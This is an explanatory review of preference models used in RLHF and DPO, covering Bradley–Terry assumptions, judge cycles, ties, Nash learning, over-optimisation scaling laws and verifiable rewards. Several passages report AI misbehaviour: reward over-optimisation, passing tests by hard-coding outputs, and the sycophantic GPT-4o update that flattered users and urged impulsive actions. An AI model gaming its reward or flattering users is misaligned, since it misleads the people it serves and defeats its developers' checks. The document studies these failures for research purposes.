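Choices can also have the logistic form but depend on a different score from the one developers assume. When Christiano and colleagues compared clips of robots and games, they assumed that people preferred the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues suggested instead that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how much worse its decisions were than the best ones available.

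Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and loses 1 point for every step. Two clips start from the same point. In one, the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from the goal. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a Bradley–Terry model of total reward predicts that people choose each clip half the time.

The first clip has a regret of 0 because both steps were the best available. The second has a regret of 4 because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If the log-odds of preferring the first clip equal the difference in regret, people should prefer it 98% of the time. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses a similar example to justify a DPO-style loss for robots based on the quality of each decision rather than its immediate reward.

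Knox and colleagues fitted both models to people's choices between short segments of behaviour. The regret model predicted these choices better, and the rewards learned with it were closer to what people wanted, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Changes in the robot's prospects also helped to predict people's choices, beyond what total reward could explain. Knox and colleagues left tests with deep learning to future work.

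A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), describes what a developer learns by assuming that people judge by total reward when they actually judge by regret. The fitted score is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best available action and negative for any worse one. It therefore measures how good a decision is rather than the reward for its outcome.

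According to the same paper, the two models make identical predictions when both segments start in the same state and reach an end, and each action has a predictable result. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, because they start from the same text and each new token is added to it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* therefore reports that the standard RLHF method for language models can follow from either assumption.

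The difference could matter for an unfinished conversation or an AI agent halfway through a task. A labeller might prefer an agent that has just found a bug to one that has edited several files without finding it, even if neither has completed any part of the task. These labels could fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, but the score would also reflect what the labeller expects to happen next.

### Cycles in judgements made by language models

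Language models now often replace human labellers and can compare far more pairs. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared responses from three models, two at a time. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, ran each order twice, and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each of its two possible answers.

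| Models that wrote the responses | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First clearly ahead, other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two similar, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of choices for a triple form a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is not far below this. Reversing the order of the responses changed its preference in at least one pair on more than 96% of the instructions. Its cycles are therefore weak evidence of a stable cyclical preference.

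GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the responses came from similar models and when the order of the responses had a larger effect on its choices. Some cycles remained even on instructions where order never changed its preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge uses different criteria for different pairs, much as Tversky suggested of people. Unlike human inconsistency, this error may not average out over repeated judgements, because a language model at its most deterministic setting usually gives nearly the same answer each time.

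When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models, averaging over instructions removed the cycles, and the departures from Bradley–Terry could be small. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo's own responses tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's would also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, and the actual rate was 72%.

Small departures still affected the rankings. Many benchmarks rank models by their win rates against one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of the models always kept the same rank. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking closer to people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. With both methods adjusted for response length, the rank correlation with those votes was 96.4%, compared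 with 95.0% for a fixed opponent. Bradley–Terry can therefore summarise average performance well, even if it doesn't fit the judgements on individual instructions.

RLHF and DPO train on those individual judgements, so reducing cycles among them is also useful. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than choosing one order at random. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but increased the number of cycles, and allowing it to declare ties increased both. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from better prompts as limited, and proposes removing intransitive preferences from the data used to train judges.

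Both judges in the study by Xu and colleagues are now several generations old. The stronger one produced far fewer cycles, so current models may produce fewer still, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### What one label per pair can and cannot show

People's choices can form cycles through indecision alone, just as a random judge's can. Regenwetter and colleagues had 20 choices from each student for each pair, and counted cycles using one choice per pair at a time. About 11% of triples were cycles in each of the two sets of cash gambles, and 3% in the set with other prizes. A few students had rates close to the 25% expected from coin-flipping. But most of the students with high counts showed no significant violation of the inequalities, so the number of cycles is a poor measure of how cyclical someone's preferences are.

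Near-ties are a particular problem when people must choose one option, as they did in both Tversky's experiments and the later replication. If a labeller has no preference among three responses, the majority choices for each pair have a 25% chance of forming a cycle, even if each comparison is repeated many times. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they are indifferent.

Agreement rates between labellers are similarly ambiguous. Suppose two random labellers agree on 70% of pairs. One explanation is that for every pair, 82% of people prefer one response and 18% the other. Another is that everyone agrees on 40% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Under Bradley–Terry, the first explanation gives a reward gap of 1.5 for every pair, while the second gives an infinite gap for the 40% and no gap for the rest.

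Repeated choices by the same labellers can distinguish inconsistency from differences in taste. In Tversky's data on gambles a and e, two choices by the same student match 65% of the time, while choices by two different students match only 52% of the time. The students were somewhat inconsistent, but they also had different preferences. With one choice from each student, we would see only the 52% agreement, and the group would appear to be choosing almost at random.

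Smaller violations of the triangle condition take more repeated labels to detect. For a two-thirds cycle, about 13 independent labels per pair are enough for the sum of the log-odds to be twice its standard error on average. The milder 70–70–75 example needs about 170 per pair. Collecting these labels from many people would test whether a single score fits the group. Testing whether individuals have cyclical preferences requires repeated judgements from each person, with enough other work in between that they don't remember their earlier answers. This is harder with distinctive texts than with gambles.

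Another test needs only one label per pair, provided that all three pairs in each set of three responses are labelled. Under Bradley–Terry, a cycle in one direction is exactly as likely as a cycle in the other, whatever the scores. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each answer 1,000 prompts, and a different person labels each pair. The number of prompts where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A should be about the same as the number where all three results are reversed. Coin-flipping would give about 125 of each. But if, on every prompt, two-thirds of people preferred A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A, there would be about 296 cycles in that direction and 37 in the other. The test would miss cycles that cancel out because they run in different directions on different prompts. It also requires separate labellers for the three pairs, because a person who ranked all three responses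 consistently would never produce a cycle, even if the group's preferences were cyclical.

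## Training experiments that test or replace each assumption

Measuring whether training has improved a language model takes many human judgements, and following its progress through training takes many more. Researchers often avoid collecting these judgements by using a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of people. It labels the training pairs and later scores the trained model's responses, and the researchers treat its scores as the true quality.

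### Gold rewards in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses from a language model, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs, then optimised the language model's output against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

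Best-of-n sampling optimises against a proxy by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. One of the researchers' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the selected answer was about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic (with n = 30,000, the selected answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55), so they averaged over many prompts.

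A gold reward model gives each response a single number, so its labels cannot contain stable preference cycles or disagreements between people that a single score cannot represent. If researchers also sample each label with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores, the Bradley–Terry model is true by construction. Gao and colleagues instead always label the response with the higher gold score as the winner, however small the gap, which departs from Bradley–Terry but still lets a single score rank every response correctly.

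Experiments of this kind can therefore show the effect of too few labels, a small reward model or too much optimisation, but not that of structural misspecification. Gao and colleagues add that reward models tend to be similar, so a proxy may match a gold model better than it would match human preferences.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used only to pick the best of several responses needs only to rank them correctly, so any increasing function of the true reward would work equally well. In their view, the Bradley–Terry model does more than this use requires, because it also predicts how often people prefer one response to another.

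One proposal is to replace the Bradley–Terry reward model with an ordinary classifier. Each preference pair becomes two training examples, with the preferred response labelled as a win and the rejected one as a loss. The classifier sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won, and the log-odds of that prediction are the response's score. This allows the use of standard tools such as boosted decision trees.

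With unlimited labels on random pairs, the classifier learns each response's average win rate. This also determines the Bradley–Terry ranking, so the two methods agree on the order of the responses but not on the size of the gaps. For example, if responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and labellers compare all pairs equally often, the average win rates are 19%, 50% and 81%. The log-odds are then −1.42, 0 and 1.42, so the gaps between adjacent responses are 1.42 instead of 1.

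This difference doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, but it changes the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective. With the reference policy used earlier (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1, the best policy is (0.10, 0.24, 0.66) for the classifier's scores and (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) for the true rewards. Raising β to 1.42 would correct the policy in this example because both reward gaps are too large by the same factor, but usually no single β would correct every gap. The argument from ordering therefore works for best-of-n, but not for DPO or RLHF with a KL penalty, because their policies depend on the size of the reward gaps.

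Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the gold score of the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and kept their advantage as the number of labels varied from 5,000 to 40,000. When the researchers varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, the Bradley–Terry models did better below 10%, but the classifiers' scores fell less as the errors increased.

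The researchers generated their labels with a logistic function of the gold reward gap, so these results don't show that Bradley–Terry misdescribes people. The Bradley–Terry model often did worse than the classifier even though it had the correct form. This is likely because the classifier's simpler target is easier to learn from noisy labels, and best-of-500 doesn't penalise the classifier for getting the reward gaps wrong.

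The same researchers also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, which makes labelling errors common. For example, if the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and labels follow Bradley–Terry, only about 67% of labels favour the better response. Pairing responses to different prompts widens the average gap in quality, and it improved the reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were alike.

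Standard DPO can't use such records the way RLHF's reward model can, because the unknown term β log Z cancels from DPO's loss only when both responses answer the same prompt. Z differs between prompts. It is less clear how well people could supply this kind of data, since a gold reward model can easily compare a poem with the answer to an unrelated maths question, but a person might not know how to choose.

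### Small errors in near-certain preferences

A Bradley–Terry model also predicts preferences between responses that nobody has compared directly. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that small errors in other preferences can greatly change these predictions.

In their example, people prefer a to c 99% of the time and c to b 2% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives a predicted preference of 67% for a over b. Now suppose that two training runs both learn the 2% correctly but miss the 99% by about one percentage point, in opposite directions:

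| | a over c | c over b | Predicted preference for a over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 99% | 2% | 67% |
| Run 1 | 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% |
| Run 2 | 98.01% | 2% | 50% |

(The paper gives 96% for run 1, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

The two runs disagree because 99.99% corresponds to log-odds of 9.2 and 98.01% to only 3.9. Bradley–Terry adds log-odds, so the whole difference of 5.3 carries over to the prediction for a over b. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same problem affects every preference model based on a smooth, symmetrical S-shaped function of score differences, including Thurstone's. Their formula for Bradley–Terry implies that an error in one of the two known preferences more than doubles in the prediction across 7.4% of all possible combinations of those preferences. They also prove that such sensitive regions are smaller in models of rankings of three or more responses.

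RLHF's reward model and DPO's implicit reward can both have this problem because they use the same formula. Labels often can't prevent it either, because when all the sampled labels agree, they put no upper limit on the reward gap.

This creates a conflict in choosing which pairs to label. Sun and colleagues' theory of how Bradley–Terry models learn implies that pairs with fairly similar rewards are better, because the size of a very large gap is hard to estimate. But their argument for comparing different prompts implies that wide gaps are better, because labellers then make fewer mistakes. Wide gaps are better for learning the order of responses, but the KL-regularised policy depends on reward differences, which are easier to learn from narrower gaps.

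### Allowing labellers to declare a tie

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties. If two responses are equally good, it predicts that each wins half the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to two older extensions of the model that do allow ties.

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive between two responses is below some threshold. A response then wins with probability σ(reward gap − threshold). Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning, which keeps the odds of winning against losing the same as under Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues set the tie parameter in both models so that equally good responses tie half the time.

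| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry: better response wins | Rao–Kupper: better response wins / tie | Davidson: better response wins / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% / 50% | 25% / 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% / 42% | 39% / 47% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% / 11% | 67% / 30% |

Adapting DPO is easy because the implicit reward comes from the KL-regularised objective, not from Bradley–Terry. It can be used with any preference model that computes probabilities from the reward gap alone. When two responses are tied, the new losses push the gap in implicit reward towards zero, which moves the policy towards the reference policy's odds between them. Developers could change the loss of a separate reward model in the same way.

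The researchers tested this on translation from Chinese and French into English, and on summaries of Reddit posts. For each source sentence, a model wrote 32 translations, and an automatic quality measure scored them. They treated the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For the summaries, they treated the pair with the smallest gap in a DPO model's implicit reward as tied.

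When Chen and colleagues added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO's training data, with the slightly better response marked as the winner, quality fell at nearly every level of KL divergence. The trained models also stayed closer to the reference policy. Both effects make sense if the labels on tied pairs are close to random, because the best policy for a 50% preference keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses. The variants that recognise ties trained on the same pairs without losing quality, and they also stayed closer to the reference policy.

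Like the gold-reward experiments, the translation tests used a single automatic score, which cannot produce cyclic preferences, so the benefit they show comes from modelling near-ties better.

### Preference models without a single score

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models and the classifier still give each response one score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a more general probabilistic reward model and derives Bradley–Terry from it by making assumptions about the distributions. To represent a cycle of preferences, however, a model has to let the value of a response depend on the response it is compared with.

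*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does this by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, (x_i, y_i), and the log-odds that people prefer i to j are

x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes x_i − x_j, which is Bradley–Terry with x as the reward.

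Each pair of numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane. Bradley–Terry puts all the points on one straight line, but the general model can place them all around the origin. For the two-thirds cycle, a, b and c can each be placed 0.895 from the origin, 120 degrees apart. The log-odds of a over b, b over c, and c over a are then all 0.693, or log 2. The model therefore predicts the correct 67% for every pair, while the best Bradley–Terry model predicts 50%.

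Two numbers per response are enough to reproduce any preference probabilities among three responses, as long as none is exactly 0 or 1, and longer lists can capture more complicated patterns. The model also processes each response only once. For ten responses, it computes ten lists of numbers and combines them to predict all 45 pairwise preferences, whereas a network that takes both responses as input would have to run on every pair.

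DPO can handle ties by changing its loss, but it can't adopt this model that way because its implicit reward would still be one number for each response. The general model also doesn't provide a single reward for RLHF to maximise, so both methods need a new objective.

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces reward maximisation with a game. Two policies each produce a response, and people choose between them. The aim is to find a policy π that solves

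max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where π′ is a rival policy. The two players have the same options, so the solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, this objective still makes sense when preferences form a cycle.

In the two-thirds cycle, the Nash solution gives each response a third of the time. RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if labellers compare all pairs equally often and the reference policy is uniform, but this result depends on how often they compare each pair. When labellers rarely compared c with a, both methods gave response a almost every time. With unlimited labels, a general preference model would still learn the correct rate for c against a, so Nash learning would keep the even split.

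The methods give different results when preferences form an uneven cycle, even with equal sampling. Suppose people prefer a to b 90% of the time, b to c 60% of the time, and c to a 60% of the time. Response a has the highest average win rate, 65%, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks it first and predicts that 60% of people prefer it to c, when only 40% do. The next table assumes a uniform reference policy.

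| Method | a | b | c | Highest win rate of any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.02% | 1.5% | 60% |
| Nash learning, no KL penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% |
| Nash learning, β = 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% | 53% |

A policy that always gives c beats the RLHF policy 60% of the time. Nash learning favours c instead, because c beats a and loses only narrowly to b. The policy it learns still gives a and b sometimes, because a policy that always gave c would lose to one that always gave b.

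The last row uses the regularised version of the game, in which each policy pays β times its KL divergence from the reference. The solution has a familiar form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the rate at which people prefer y to the policy's own responses. This is the formula for RLHF's best policy with the win rate in place of the reward. As with IPO, which measures win rates against a fixed set of responses, the same β holds the policy closer to the reference than it would in RLHF.

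The win rate w changes whenever the policy does, which makes training harder. A policy that always moved to whichever response beat its latest version would cycle from a to c to b and back to a. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes Nash-MD, an algorithm that compares the policy's responses with those of a mixture of its current and initial versions. The paper proves that Nash-MD converges to the solution if the policy can set each response's probability separately. It also adapts the algorithm to neural networks and tests it on summarising Reddit posts.

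How much this can improve on Bradley–Terry depends on how often preferences form cycles. In the uneven cycle, the Bradley–Terry model's predictions would match people's choices 57% of the time, and a perfect pairwise model's would match 70%. When preferences follow Bradley–Terry, a general model can't predict them any better, and Nash learning without a penalty picks the highest-reward response, as RLHF would. Cycles were rare in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements, so the average gain on data like that would probably be much smaller than in these examples.

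Nash learning also follows the majority rather than the strength of people's preferences, so in the 60/40 example without noise it favours A, even though B has higher average utility. Its worst case is still better than RLHF's under the distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues.

### Over-optimisation in RLHF

Experiments on the KL penalty ask how far a policy can move from the reference before the learned reward misleads it. The 2022 study by Gao and colleagues gave the classic answer, using GPT-3 models. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted two curves for the gold reward:

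- best-of-n sampling: d × (u − v × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (u − v × log d)

The constants u and v are fitted separately for each method, where u describes the early gains from optimisation and v describes the damage that eventually outweighs them. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

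To compare the shapes, choose constants that make both curves peak at a gold reward of 1 and a divergence of 4 nats:

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.85 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

Best-of-n has lost all its gains at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times the divergence of its own peak. In the experiments, the two peaks were at different divergences because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The same caution applies to comparisons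 of RLHF with DPO.

Larger proxy reward models reduced the damage smoothly. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels improved results, but training on the same labels four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

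Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Adding one had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. The policy stopped earlier, but its gold reward at any given divergence didn't measurably change. The penalty raised the proxy reward at that divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

This benefit is weaker than the theory might suggest, but consistent with it. Maximising the KL-regularised objective gives the highest learned reward for a given divergence, but does not guarantee true quality. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each step, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

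If true quality and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would keep rising, so such errors can't explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. The labels all came from one gold score, so over-optimisation can happen without cyclic preferences or disagreement between people.

If unfamiliar responses are the problem, new labels should help. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh responses during training, assuming that u and v stayed the same and that the distances d added up. With the constants in the table, one run to 16 nats (d = 4) ends at a gold reward of 0.61, while two runs of d = 2, with a new proxy for the second, would end at a gold reward of 2. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number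 of rounds.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference records and seven values of β. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops pushing two responses apart once the preferred one leads by a fixed margin. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset.

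For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence to a peak, then fell. The smallest model did worst and moved furthest from the reference. IPO kept the divergence lower at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and a dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while the win rate fell.

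For models of a given size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training measurements were of little use for detecting the problem. Correcting for response length did not remove it. The implicit reward was more closely correlated with length in smaller models, which suggests that these models relied on simple features when they couldn't learn better ones.

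Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and Gao and colleagues used that form for best-of-n. The data therefore show that DPO's win rate rises and then falls as KL divergence grows, but they don't show that the curve's shape is closer to RLHF's than to best-of-n's.

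The heights of the curves are even harder to compare. Gao and colleagues measured a gold score, which has no upper limit, while the DPO study measured a win rate, which can't exceed 100%. Gao and colleagues also used the same gold model to label the training data and score the results. In the DPO study, humans labelled the training data and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results, so some of the fall in win rate could reflect differences between the labellers' preferences and the judge's. Neither study trained both methods on the same labels.

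The hump also has a different cause in each method. RLHF's reward model scores some of the policy's new responses too highly, while the DPO loss only weakly constrains the probabilities of responses outside the data. The objection to Song and colleagues' counterexample was that DPO training might not produce a policy that favours such responses.

Rafailov and colleagues partly answered that objection with a small experiment. They built a simple neural network to choose among the 27 paths through a tree with three options at each of three steps. They first gave it supervised training on three paths, then trained it on a single preference record using DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods tended to move a large share of the probability to paths outside that record, at every β they tried. DPO's results varied considerably between repeats, as expected if many policies fit the record equally well.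 One record is an extreme case, but even a large preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible texts.

### How far the labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy may use M comparisons in any way it likes, but its KL divergence from the reference can't exceed K. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

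s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to the current prompt.

The two terms limit the gain for different reasons. The best of n random rewards grows only as roughly the square root of log n. A policy with a KL budget of K can select about as strongly as if it chose from e^K candidates. The labels also limit the number of useful candidates, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and only a fraction p of those are relevant to the prompt.

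For example, with s = 1, p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the gain can be at most 2 at a divergence of 2 nats. This limit rises to 3.6 at 6.4 nats and then stays constant. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum only to 4.2. Developers should therefore increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of labels. The bound applies however the labels are used, so within this theoretical model it limits DPO as much as RLHF.

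Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward each achieved on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, with best-of-n and noiseless labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish it from √log M for that proxy. With noiseless labels, the larger proxies gave clearer evidence for √log M.

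The pattern persisted when the researchers sampled labels from a Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels. It also persisted when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation to the ideal policy π*, computed by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt. RLHF and DPO share this optimal policy for a given reward, so the slow growth with M doesn't depend on the flaws of a particular training algorithm.

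The good fit is stronger evidence for the formula than for the explanation. In the theoretical model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, so a policy could gain nothing on those responses. But the experiment used new prompts and responses, and the proxies improved the results only because they generalised from the ones they were trained on. The researchers did not train policies or use human labels, but they list both as next steps.

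## Published training recipes and deployed models

Many recent training recipes combine preference training, which still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems and coding exercises. The reinforcement-learning stage doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, and some developers have also reduced the KL penalty there to almost zero or removed it.

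### Preference training in recent recipes

*Bielik v3 Small* (2025) describes small language models for Polish that the developers trained first with DPO-Positive and then with reinforcement learning. DPO-Positive is a variant of DPO that adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. The developers set β to 0.1 for DPO-Positive and the KL coefficient to 0.001 for reinforcement learning. The KL coefficient is a hundred times smaller than β, but the rewards in the two stages may be on different scales.

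*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI trained using DPO with β = 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the Olmo version of DPO divides each response's log(π/π_ref) by the response's length in tokens. A β of 5 is therefore usually no stronger a constraint than 0.1 in standard DPO. It is equivalent to a standard β of 0.1 for two 50-token responses, 0.025 for two 200-token responses, and 0.0025 for two 2,000-token responses.

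Dividing by length also breaks a step in the derivation of DPO, because the term β log Z then cancels only if the two responses are equally long. When the lengths differ, minimising the loss no longer leads to exactly the same policy as RLHF.

The preference pairs for the Olmo 3 Think models, which reason at length before they answer, contain no human judgements. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers took the preferred response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Further training to imitate the larger model's responses had made the Olmo model worse, but training on the contrast between the two Qwen models' responses improved it. The developers regard this stage as a way to increase the model's abilities rather than match people's preferences.

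Pukdee and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry holds for pairs sampled in this way, but the score only compares the two models' probabilities of writing a response, and it can be very large. If the larger model gives each token a 5% higher probability, a 2,000-token response has a score of about 98. With preferences this close to certain, DPO is unlikely to reach its optimum before training ends, so the result depends heavily on the amount of training. The Olmo 3 developers made a single pass through the data and found that stopping early was important for good results.

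Bradley–Terry reward models are still useful where no program can check the answer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and uses it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, keeping both of RLHF's original assumptions.

### Rewards that a program can check

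In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program runs the model's code against tests, or compares its final answer with a known one, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that this removes both RLHF's reward-model stage and DPO's pairwise loss. The Bradley–Terry model is not used because the reward doesn't depend on comparing two responses.

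The developers of Mellum 2 chose this approach because every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data had an unambiguous automatic check. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this meant they did not have to train a reward model whose noise could dominate the learning signal.

All three developers used versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each incorrect one is 0.25 below. PPO instead trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. That network is typically as large as the policy, so by omitting it GRPO roughly halves the memory and computation, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable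 Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, and the 2025 survey still treats the penalty as standard. But DAPO, which *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes as a widely adopted variant of GRPO, omits it. The Olmo 3 developers also removed the penalty and called this common practice. They report that removing it lets the policy change more freely and did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training.

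A checkable reward weakens the main argument for the KL penalty, which is that a learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. A unit test works the same way however unusual the program is. A reward of 0 or 1 also has an upper limit, which rules out the rare but enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

The penalty can also prevent a model from learning to solve hard problems. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective at β = 0.1 solves it 69% of the time. If the reference policy succeeds only once in a million attempts, the optimal policy succeeds 2% of the time. With β = 0.001, the optimal policy would solve both problems almost every time.

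In theory, even a tiny KL penalty differs from none, because it keeps correct solutions in the same proportions as in the reference policy. It is less clear whether a coefficient as small as 0.001 preserves much variety in a training run of ordinary length.

Passing a check also doesn't guarantee that a response is right, since a program could pass its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. In Olmo 3, the reinforcement-learning data include general chat, where a language model judges the responses, and the usual argument for a penalty still applies there. The developers' experience is encouraging, but other parts of their method may have helped. GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability. The limit is measured from a recent version of the policy instead of a fixed reference, so small changes can still add up.

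### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*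 (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

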